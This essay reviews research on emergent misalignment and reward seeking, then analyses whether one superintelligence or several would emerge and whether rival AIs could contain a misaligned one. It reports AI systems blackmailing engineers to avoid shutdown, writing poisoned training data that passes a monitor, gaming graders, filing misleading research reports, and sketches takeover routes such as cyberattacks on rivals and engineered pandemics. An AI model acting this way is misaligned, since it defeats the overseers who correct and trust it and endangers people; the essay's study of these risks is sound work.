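The o3 result is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can pull a model in a bad direction. But it comes from one run at one company, so it can't show that training draws models to the same place from many starting points. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test, and an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 failed.

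### Training data that passes inspection

Developers screen training data partly to keep models from learning bad behaviour. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this screening at Anthropic. The researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor like those the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude the advantage, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, the experiment shows that training data can pass a good monitor and teach a model to misbehave.

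Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can make bad data more effective. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples of cheating, which had little wider effect, raising the rate of misaligned answers from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they mixed in harmless examples, the rate rose to 15.7% for prompts that contained a cue from the training data, but stayed close to the original level for normal prompts. They tested only small models and mostly adjusted only a small part of each network, so the effect may differ in larger models or with more thorough training. If it carries over, the edge of a bad attractor's basin would depend on the whole mixture of training data, and developers couldn't safely judge one batch without considering the rest.

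### An attractor nobody trained for

The "spiritual bliss" state mentioned earlier shows that models can settle into a pattern without anyone pushing them towards it. Anthropic described it in the May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety and behaviour. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them little instruction beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". By the 30th turn, most conversations had moved from consciousness to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty space to represent silence. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

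The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by describing hidden networks and cryptocurrency payments but ended with a few lines of Buddhist-style verse. When two copies of Claude could end their conversation, though, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching the blissful stage.

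Ko and Geiping mention a possible cause. Each copy may return a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies until a small bias becomes a large one. In principle, the same feedback could amplify a harmful bias, and tests of a single copy might not reveal it. Here it produced only gratitude and poetry, so an unplanned attractor need not be hostile.

### How wide is the bad basin?

Training on insecure code, training on bad advice on many subjects and rewarding wrong answers can all produce emergent misalignment, in models of very different sizes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to get a model to learn one narrow bad task while becoming less misaligned elsewhere. They found no strong example of a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better in general, which suggests that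 the basin is wide by this measure.

However, it usually takes a lot of bad data to make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. Internal changes appeared at lower shares, and the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

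These thresholds also depend on the questions researchers ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was normal recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A model can therefore be in the bad basin for some topics and outside it for others, so a general test may miss the problem.

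Emergent misalignment is less clearly an attractor in the full sense. Different models do end up in similar states while they are being trained on bad examples. But once training stops, a misaligned model stays as it is only because its parameters no longer change. None of these experiments shows a force that would draw a partly corrected model back towards bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning is more likely to create such a force, since a rewarded habit becomes more common and then earns further reward. The o3 experiment is therefore closer to the kind of attractor that the argument for doom depends on, although the behaviour it measured is much less dramatic than praise for Nazis.

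### Can developers bring a model back out?

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage with little retraining. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to normal by the end of the retraining.

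Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can survive much longer retraining. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, a misaligned GPT-4o looked almost normal on standard questions. When the questions also asked for Python formatting, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. At that rate, a tester who knew to include the request and collected 100 answers would find no misaligned ones about two times in three. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. In some models, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the bad behaviour back, even when they told the model to do the opposite.

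*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which released AI models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic then wrote new training data, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten with little loss of ability.

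Developers can evidently correct failures that they know how to measure. But a model that does well on a known test may not do well in new situations. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for misbehaviour in models from six developers, using new simulations, and found several kinds. Reward seeking makes this problem worse because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward seeker which behaviour the grader penalises.

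### Do models from different developers fall into the same one?

There is good evidence that models from different companies share a weakness to emergent misalignment. It appears in models from OpenAI and from two Chinese companies, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and DeepSeek. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training strengthened similar features in all four models they examined. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same internal direction. The paper also identifies such a direction before any bad training, which suggests that the weakness comes from the original training on human text. Developers use much the same text, so their models probably learn many of the same villainous characters. That weakens the hope that humanlike AIs from different companies would each go wrong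 in their own way.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows, however, that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues found differences even among versions of GPT-4o. Those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

Conversations also show that models from different developers can share a broad tendency and keep their own style. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, models from four developers reached the spiritual bliss state, but their conversations ended in partly separate regions. In Ko and Geiping's experiment, each model still drifted to its own region when the researchers stopped assigning sides in the debate.

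Models that share a weakness will fail in the same way only if their training pushes them in a similar direction. In most of these experiments, researchers did this by choosing bad data, so a developer with clean data might avoid the problem even if a rival does not. Reward seeking is more worrying because every major developer uses reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. This kind of reasoning is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but nobody has yet measured in several companies' models whether reward seeking grows during training as it did in o3.

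### From small models to superintelligence

These experiments mostly involve small models, or brief additional training of larger ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could readily spot it, and the short training had left most of the network unchanged. Longer reinforcement learning could alter a model in ways that their tools would miss.

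The misbehaviour is also a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. A model that recommends robbing a bank to a stranger is imitating a villain, and a capable AI with bad goals would have good reason not to sound like one. Some models already recognize tests of this kind. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's wishes and the grader's as a test and sided with the user. As models get better at recognizing tests, good results will become weaker evidence of good goals. Greater ability might also help, for instance if a more capable model could learn a narrow bad task without taking on a villain's whole character. Experiments on small models can't show which effect will be larger.

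The reassuring results about retraining also leave out an effect from the earlier model of Christiano's basin, in which corrections became less effective as an AI's goals got worse, because the AI cooperated less. The misaligned GPT-4o could not refuse new training data or tamper with it, so its bad character did not make it harder to correct. An AI that could interfere with its own retraining might be much harder to correct, even if its goals had gone wrong in exactly the same way.

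## Will there be one dominant superintelligence or several?

How much harm an AI in a bad attractor can do depends on how far ahead of everyone else it is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage and take over the world. Even a very large lead may not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom thinks an AI in a similar position would be more likely to use its advantage, since it might lack the scruples, caution and internal disagreements that hold governments back.

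### The intelligence explosion

The main reason to expect such a lead is an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that beats humans at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) repeats Good's argument and adds that a flaw in one generation could pass to all the later ones.

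Bostrom expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. People supply the effort at first. Once the AI supplies most of it, the effort grows as the AI becomes more capable, and how fast the AI improves depends on whether further improvement gets harder or easier.

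Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If improvement gets harder, so that its rate rises only with the square root of ability, ability grows with the square of elapsed time. The leader is then 1.78 times as able as the follower after 12 months, but only 1.11 times as able after 60.

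If improvement gets easier, its rate might rise with the square of ability. For example, ability could follow 12/(12 − t), where t is months since the start. At month 11 the leader is at 12 and the follower at 3. By month 11.9 the leader is at 120, while the follower is still below 4. The formula gives infinity at month 12, so real growth would have to hit some limit before then, but the leader could already be far ahead.

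### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated these possibilities on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in which one project finds a design that can improve itself and soon overtakes the rest of the world. One of his main examples was the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's. Since only humans have gone to the Moon, he argued, a few changes to a general reasoning system can make an enormous difference.

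Hanson expected growth to be spread across many organisations. In Hanson's view, ability comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which firms buy, copy and leak to one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither let one small group outgrow everyone else combined. Hanson still expected fast growth. *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about a society of digitally copied human minds, describes an economy that doubles every month or so. Even at that speed, nobody necessarily gains a decisive lead if everyone trades and shares in the growth.

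Later developments partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models owe their abilities more to a general training method than to a library of hand-built knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But training them takes huge amounts of text and computing power, and several companies have reached similar results within months of one another, as Hanson's view suggests. All of this is weak evidence about what will happen once AIs do most of the research, which is when Yudkowsky expects the jump.

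### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/d) times as capable as the follower. The table gives this ratio for leads of one, three and six months at several doubling times.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3.5 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
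| 0.25 months | 16 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. It previously estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but the trend among models released in 2024 and 2025 is about twice as fast. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead would have models that can complete tasks less than twice as long as its rivals' models can. Growth would have to speed up by another factor of three and a half for the same lead to mean tasks eight times as long.

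These factors don't translate directly into power. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't twice as likely to win a conflict. The calculation also holds the lead fixed at three months, but a follower may shorten it by copying the leader, and a leader may lengthen it by buying more chips.

### Attack, defence and delay

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out how likely a single winner is once at least one power-seeking AI exists. In their simplest model, the first AI to become capable enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second AI starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same level. The first AI wins if

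attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. The defence is ready on day 18, well before the attack, so both AIs survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, the attack comes before the second AI can defend itself. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in these durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

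The time it takes an AI to reach the necessary level doesn't appear in the inequality, because both AIs go through the same process. A sudden jump could still matter by making the leader capable enough to prepare an attack in days instead of months.

An AI that could win might also choose not to attack. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to it, leaving its rival alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth nothing. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. But if a failed attack is worth 49, almost as much as leaving the rival alone, a 2% chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless it expects a substantial penalty for failing.

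More rivals make a single winner less likely, since the leader has to defeat all of them. A leader with a 90% chance of beating each of four rivals has about a 66% chance of beating all four if the outcomes are independent. If the four share a security hole, however, its chance could still be close to 90%.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival may be about to attack. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of its progress to help companies agree on shared safety standards, and acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. An unwelcome side effect of such openness is that a power-seeking AI could use the same information to judge whether it was in the lead.

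### The case for several

Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a single winner is unlikely. To pull away from its rivals, an AI would have to double its capability in much less time than they need to catch up. Yudkowsky's early work assumed that an AI would think at about the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of steps a second, and could improve itself within hours or even seconds. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and training a successor often takes three to six months. A leader with a three-month head start might train one successor before its rivals caught up. Getting new chips and electricity also takes months or years.

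Millidge also thinks returns to self-improvement are probably diminishing. Developers must keep doubling the resources they put into training to get the same improvement in a model's predictions. But there are counterexamples, such as computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades. An AI might also learn while it works, or improve the ordinary software around it, without waiting for a full training run.

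The economic evidence on hardware limits is unclear. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading developers to estimate how well extra research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. One of its two models suggests that it can do so quite well, but the other suggests it can't. If the second is right, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

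Even an AI with a large lead would need to use it to gain control before the lead ran out. Millidge considers elections and business too slow for this if the lead is only a few months, and sees a cyberattack on rival developers as the most obvious fast route. The attacker could delete their models or plant hard-to-find faults in their training code. Millidge thinks cybersecurity generally favours defence, but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. The same research suggests that, with enough investment, a defender can find nearly all such holes.

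A single winner could also emerge gradually. If an AI's resources grow in proportion to what it already has, a small early lead can become a huge difference in absolute terms. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as Civilization, where the largest empire usually overwhelms its computer-controlled opponents. Human players do better against such an empire because they see the danger and form a coalition. Millidge expects AIs to do the same, which would prevent a single winner unless growth was extremely fast. This assumes that the AIs would be willing to form a coalition and could do so in time.

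### How close are the developers?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. When Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the top two again came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

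A gap of three points is roughly ten weeks of progress. According to Epoch AI, the record on the index rose from about 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. But the uncertainty in a single model's score can be as large as the gap. During that year, the record passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, then to OpenAI again. The best model with openly available weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leaders on a version of the index for cybersecurity.

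Followers can keep up by reading published research, hiring one another's staff, and training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. But a company can distill only a model it has access to, and the leading laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI data that show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model. Public rankings could therefore miss a lead that opens up inside one company. Outsiders do occasionally get access to unreleased models. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

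On the public evidence, several developers would be within a few months of one another if the first superintelligence appeared soon. This doesn't rule out a single winner, because, as Millidge points out, people who believe in a single winner would also predict a close race beforehand. A ten-week lead is small when capability doubles every 3.5 months, but it means about 5 times the capability if doubling takes a month and about 1,000 times if it takes a week.

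### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analysing the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

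In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering, while Anthropic's had not. Anthropic's later speed-up might therefore be a delayed effect of the same technical advance, in which case the lead changed hands without any self-improvement loop.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that one version of this measure at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times faster. However, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated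 research at once. If so, the change is a one-off and is weak evidence about future growth.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and listed this gap between loss and capability among the reasons not to rely on loss alone. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore not evidence that capability is doubling seven times as fast.

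AI could not yet do the whole job of an AI researcher when Epoch AI tested it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialised chip and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results. At equal training time, Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by copying older techniques, and Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then wrote misleading reports of their results. Newer models that had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training did better but still did not match the human method.

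These findings are compatible because AI can speed up a research team by writing its code and running its experiments while people still choose the ideas and judge the results. The pace then depends partly on those people, which keeps growth far from the bottom row of the table. But Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. If every developer's progress doubled in speed, cutting the doubling time from 3.5 months to 1.75, the same three-month lead would amount to a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.8.

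### How many minds is a million copies?

The number of AI agents is growing much faster than the number of developers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that a workforce of a few thousand within one laboratory will become the equivalent of tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands as AIs take over research work. Most of these agents will be copies of a few models.

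Whether those copies count as one AI depends on what might go wrong. If they all have the same goal for the future, they can act as a single contender for power even when they run in different countries. They have no such shared goal if each aims only for a high score on its own task, and they may even compete. Two copies working for rival companies under different instructions would pursue different tasks, but they would share any flaws that came from their training.

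Ecologists measure diversity by the effective number of species, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each species' share. The same measure can be applied to AI models. Suppose two billion agents run on five models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The sum of the squares is 0.285, so the effective number of models is about 3.5, regardless of how many agents there are. If the two largest models share a dangerous flaw and we count them as one, the effective number falls to about 1.9.

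Having many copies of an AI could also help its developer stay ahead. Millidge notes that human empires and companies eventually suffer from poor communication and members who put their own interests first. Copies of one AI might largely avoid both problems, since they could exchange internal data far faster than people can talk and might have no competing interests. The advantages of size could then last much longer for an AI than for any human organisation.

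Some of the forces that keep rival developers close in capability also make their AIs more alike. Distillation helps a follower catch up by training its model to imitate the leader's answers. Millidge has suggested that AIs could even exchange parts of their trained networks, much as bacteria exchange genes. A world with ten nearly equally powerful developers could therefore have only two or three AIs different enough that a flaw in one would probably be absent from the others.

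## Could rival AIs hold a dangerous one in check?

If several developers reach superintelligence within months of one another, a misaligned AI will have rivals of similar ability. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive such an AI, and compares it to North Korea. North Korea might well have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, which include an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Today it is a poor, isolated state that much stronger countries can keep in check. Barak agrees that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it were the only one. But when many actors have superintelligence, the damage any one of them can do depends on its power relative to the rest.

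Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a similar point by distinguishing "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability only has to be enormous by present standards. A superpower, a term Drexler takes from Bostrom, has to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so at most one AI can have a particular superpower at a time, and perhaps none ever will. An AI that could break into any computer built in 2019 would have no hacking superpower if equally able AIs had since rewritten the software.

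### What the other AIs would do

Drexler expects advanced AI to consist mostly of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a machine or developing another AI service. Together these could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system pursuing broad goals. People could therefore use superintelligent services to prepare for dangerous agents before anyone built one. Some AIs would invent attacks and others would design defences, in simulations that favoured the attackers. Security services would then install the best defences, using more resources than they needed, and watch for anyone gathering the physical means for an attack. A misaligned agent that arrived later could then have no way to take over, even if it were as intelligent as any other system.

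This plan gives defenders a long head start. But Drexler acknowledges that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that a developer with fast-improving private tools might get far ahead of everyone else. Since 2019, companies have put much of their effort into general-purpose agents, so these agents may arrive before the defences are ready.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a smaller-scale idea called "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). It is supposed to work even if no single AI is safe on its own, because developers would give different AIs different incentives. An AI with a hidden aim might find a security hole and conceal it for later use. If developers reward another AI only for finding and patching holes, that AI gains more by reporting the hole than by saving it. Several such AIs could compete to find holes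 the others missed. Karnofsky thinks this could fail if the AIs cooperate against people, or if their arguments become too hard for people to judge, much as an eight-year-old might be unable to tell which of two quarrelling adults is lying.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) makes a political case for having many AIs. Naam compares a world with a single AI, built by whoever gets there first and trusted to be perfect, to a messy world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. Naam argues that the messy world would have accidents and malicious use, but would avoid the concentration of power that led to some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Naam puts the burden of proof on those who prefer a single AI, because the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments while the fear of tyranny rests on history. One reader, Rod Deyo, replied that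 diversity isn't automatically good, and asked Naam to imagine a world with a great variety of weapons of mass destruction. History supports Naam on the danger of rulers without rivals, but it is a poorer guide to Deyo's worry, because no private citizen in past plural societies had the means to kill everyone else.

### Five AIs

Whether having several AIs helps depends on how many good ones it takes to contain a bad one. Suppose there are five AIs with equal resources, each with an independent 30% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all five are good is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is 83%. The chance that three or more are misaligned is only 16%.

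Suppose each AI independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If a majority of aligned AIs can contain the rest, five AIs are about half as risky as one. If one misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, five are nearly three times as risky as one. If instead a single shared flaw decides whether all five are misaligned, the risk is 30% in both cases, the same as with one AI.

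A simple majority is only one possible dividing line. The table shows what happens when defenders need more or less than the attackers have.

| Resources defenders need for each unit the attackers have | Containment fails if this many of the five are misaligned | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all five share one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | All five | 0.2% | 30% |
| 0.5 units | Four or more | 3% | 30% |
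| 1 unit | Three or more | 16% | 30% |
| 2 units | Two or more | 47% | 30% |
| 5 units | One or more | 83% | 30% |

Five independent AIs are safer than one in the first three rows and more dangerous in the last two. The change comes at 1.5 units, because three good AIs have 1.5 times the resources of two bad ones.

If each AI has a 60% chance of being misaligned, three or more of the five will be misaligned 68% of the time, so relying on a majority is riskier than relying on a single AI. If each has a 30% chance but one of the five runs on 60% of the world's chips, that one outweighs the other four together, and the chance that misaligned AIs hold most of the resources goes back up to 30%. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that AIs from different developers share some weaknesses but not all, which puts the real figures between the two right-hand columns. If there is a 50% chance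 that the flaw is shared, the 16% in the third row rises to 23%.

People who expect good AIs to keep bad ones in check usually say the good ones need much more than a bare majority. When a reader challenged the North Korea comparison, Barak answered that the good AIs would have to dominate the bad ones as the United States dominates North Korea, and that a balance like the nuclear one between the United States and Russia would not be enough. If five AIs had equal resources and four were good, the good ones would hold 80% of the total. That is less than the 90% that Karnofsky, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, said has usually been enough for the good side to win.

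### Is defence cheap enough?

The first column of the table is one way to express the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. The balance probably differs between disease, software and physical weapons.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen engineered diseases in 2030, then releases a chemical that makes the diseases kill within hours. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI vast powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories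 by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters in buildings.

Buterin would fight disease with cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and stronger immunity. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would lower that number to about 0.83. An outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case. Continuous genetic sequencing of the environment would also make it hard to spread an unknown virus unnoticed.

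The factors multiply in full only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. An attacker could also release a disease in thousands of places at once instead of relying on people to pass it on. Buterin concedes that these defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules), but he doubts that either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario. Even a partial defence might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose if its attack failed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model gives this some support, because a leader in it holds back only when it would lose a lot by failing.

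Buterin thinks defenders have the long-run advantage in computer security. At first, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would discover many holes. Once everyone has such a tool, developers can run it on their own programs and fix the holes before release. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and it holds only if the hardware works as described. Because of this dependence on hardware, Buterin also wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them. He admits to being more optimistic than most security experts. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write software without fatal flaws, they are less powerful than the scenario assumes.

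Physical attacks could involve the widest range of weapons, including ones nobody has thought of. Barak expects the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than the damage it does. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for instance, is much harder than killing as many in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. A reader replied that superintelligences might compress a century of progress into five years and invent many lethal technologies, and that defenders would have to stop every one. If there were ten, and defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each, they would have only about a 60% chance of stopping all ten.

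The same reader noted that a defence can be possible in principle but out of reach in practice. Nobody in 1825 could have stopped an asteroid, even with a few years' warning. Barak answers that good AIs with far greater resources would discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. That helps if a weapon has a countermeasure, but otherwise defenders have to stop people and AIs from building it, which probably requires surveillance.

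Buterin is wary of that approach and would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that people sometimes have no choice but to hunt the wolves, just as police hunt murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone armour that makes murder impossible.

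### Who builds the defences, and when?

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. The dominant AI must not control every local security force, be able to hack all of their defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To meet the third condition, Buterin proposes that people use AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal only to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. Kokotajlo points out that in the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

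Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, raised a related problem. In the scenario, the best AIs have all joined one coalition, and they would also be designing the air filters and bug finders, so they could design bad ones. Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and treating any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because a misaligned AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether the gaps meant anything. Buterin had already accepted part of this criticism, writing that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. His proposals therefore assume several developers of similar strength, at least one of which has an AI that people can trust.

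Kokotajlo thinks that good AIs six months behind the leader would probably lose. Davidson finds a six-month lag acceptable because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. The lag may matter less if the leading AI has to wait for robots and factories before it can attack than if it can rely on hacking or persuasion. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead during an intelligence explosion. The leading developers were about that close in late 2026, by public measures. But Kokotajlo also expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so the trustworthy AI would tend to be behind the leader.

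Defenders can also be slow to use what they have. Barak notes that researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Yudkowsky, replying to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Superintelligent defenders could design a remedy much faster than people, but they would still need the owners of buildings and computers to install it or let them install it.

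Most AIs will also have other work to do. Barak divides the world's computing power between attack, defence and neutral commercial uses. If four good AIs each put 10% of their resources into defence and one equally resourced bad AI puts everything into attack, attack gets 2.5 times the resources of defence. The good AIs would have to commit 25% each just to match it. A hidden attacker would be weaker, because it would have to spend most of its time on its official job to avoid suspicion. Barak recommends always reserving a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety research, monitoring and protection. Competition pushes companies to reserve less, since a company that puts less into defence can put more into its products.

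### What if every AI obeys its owner?

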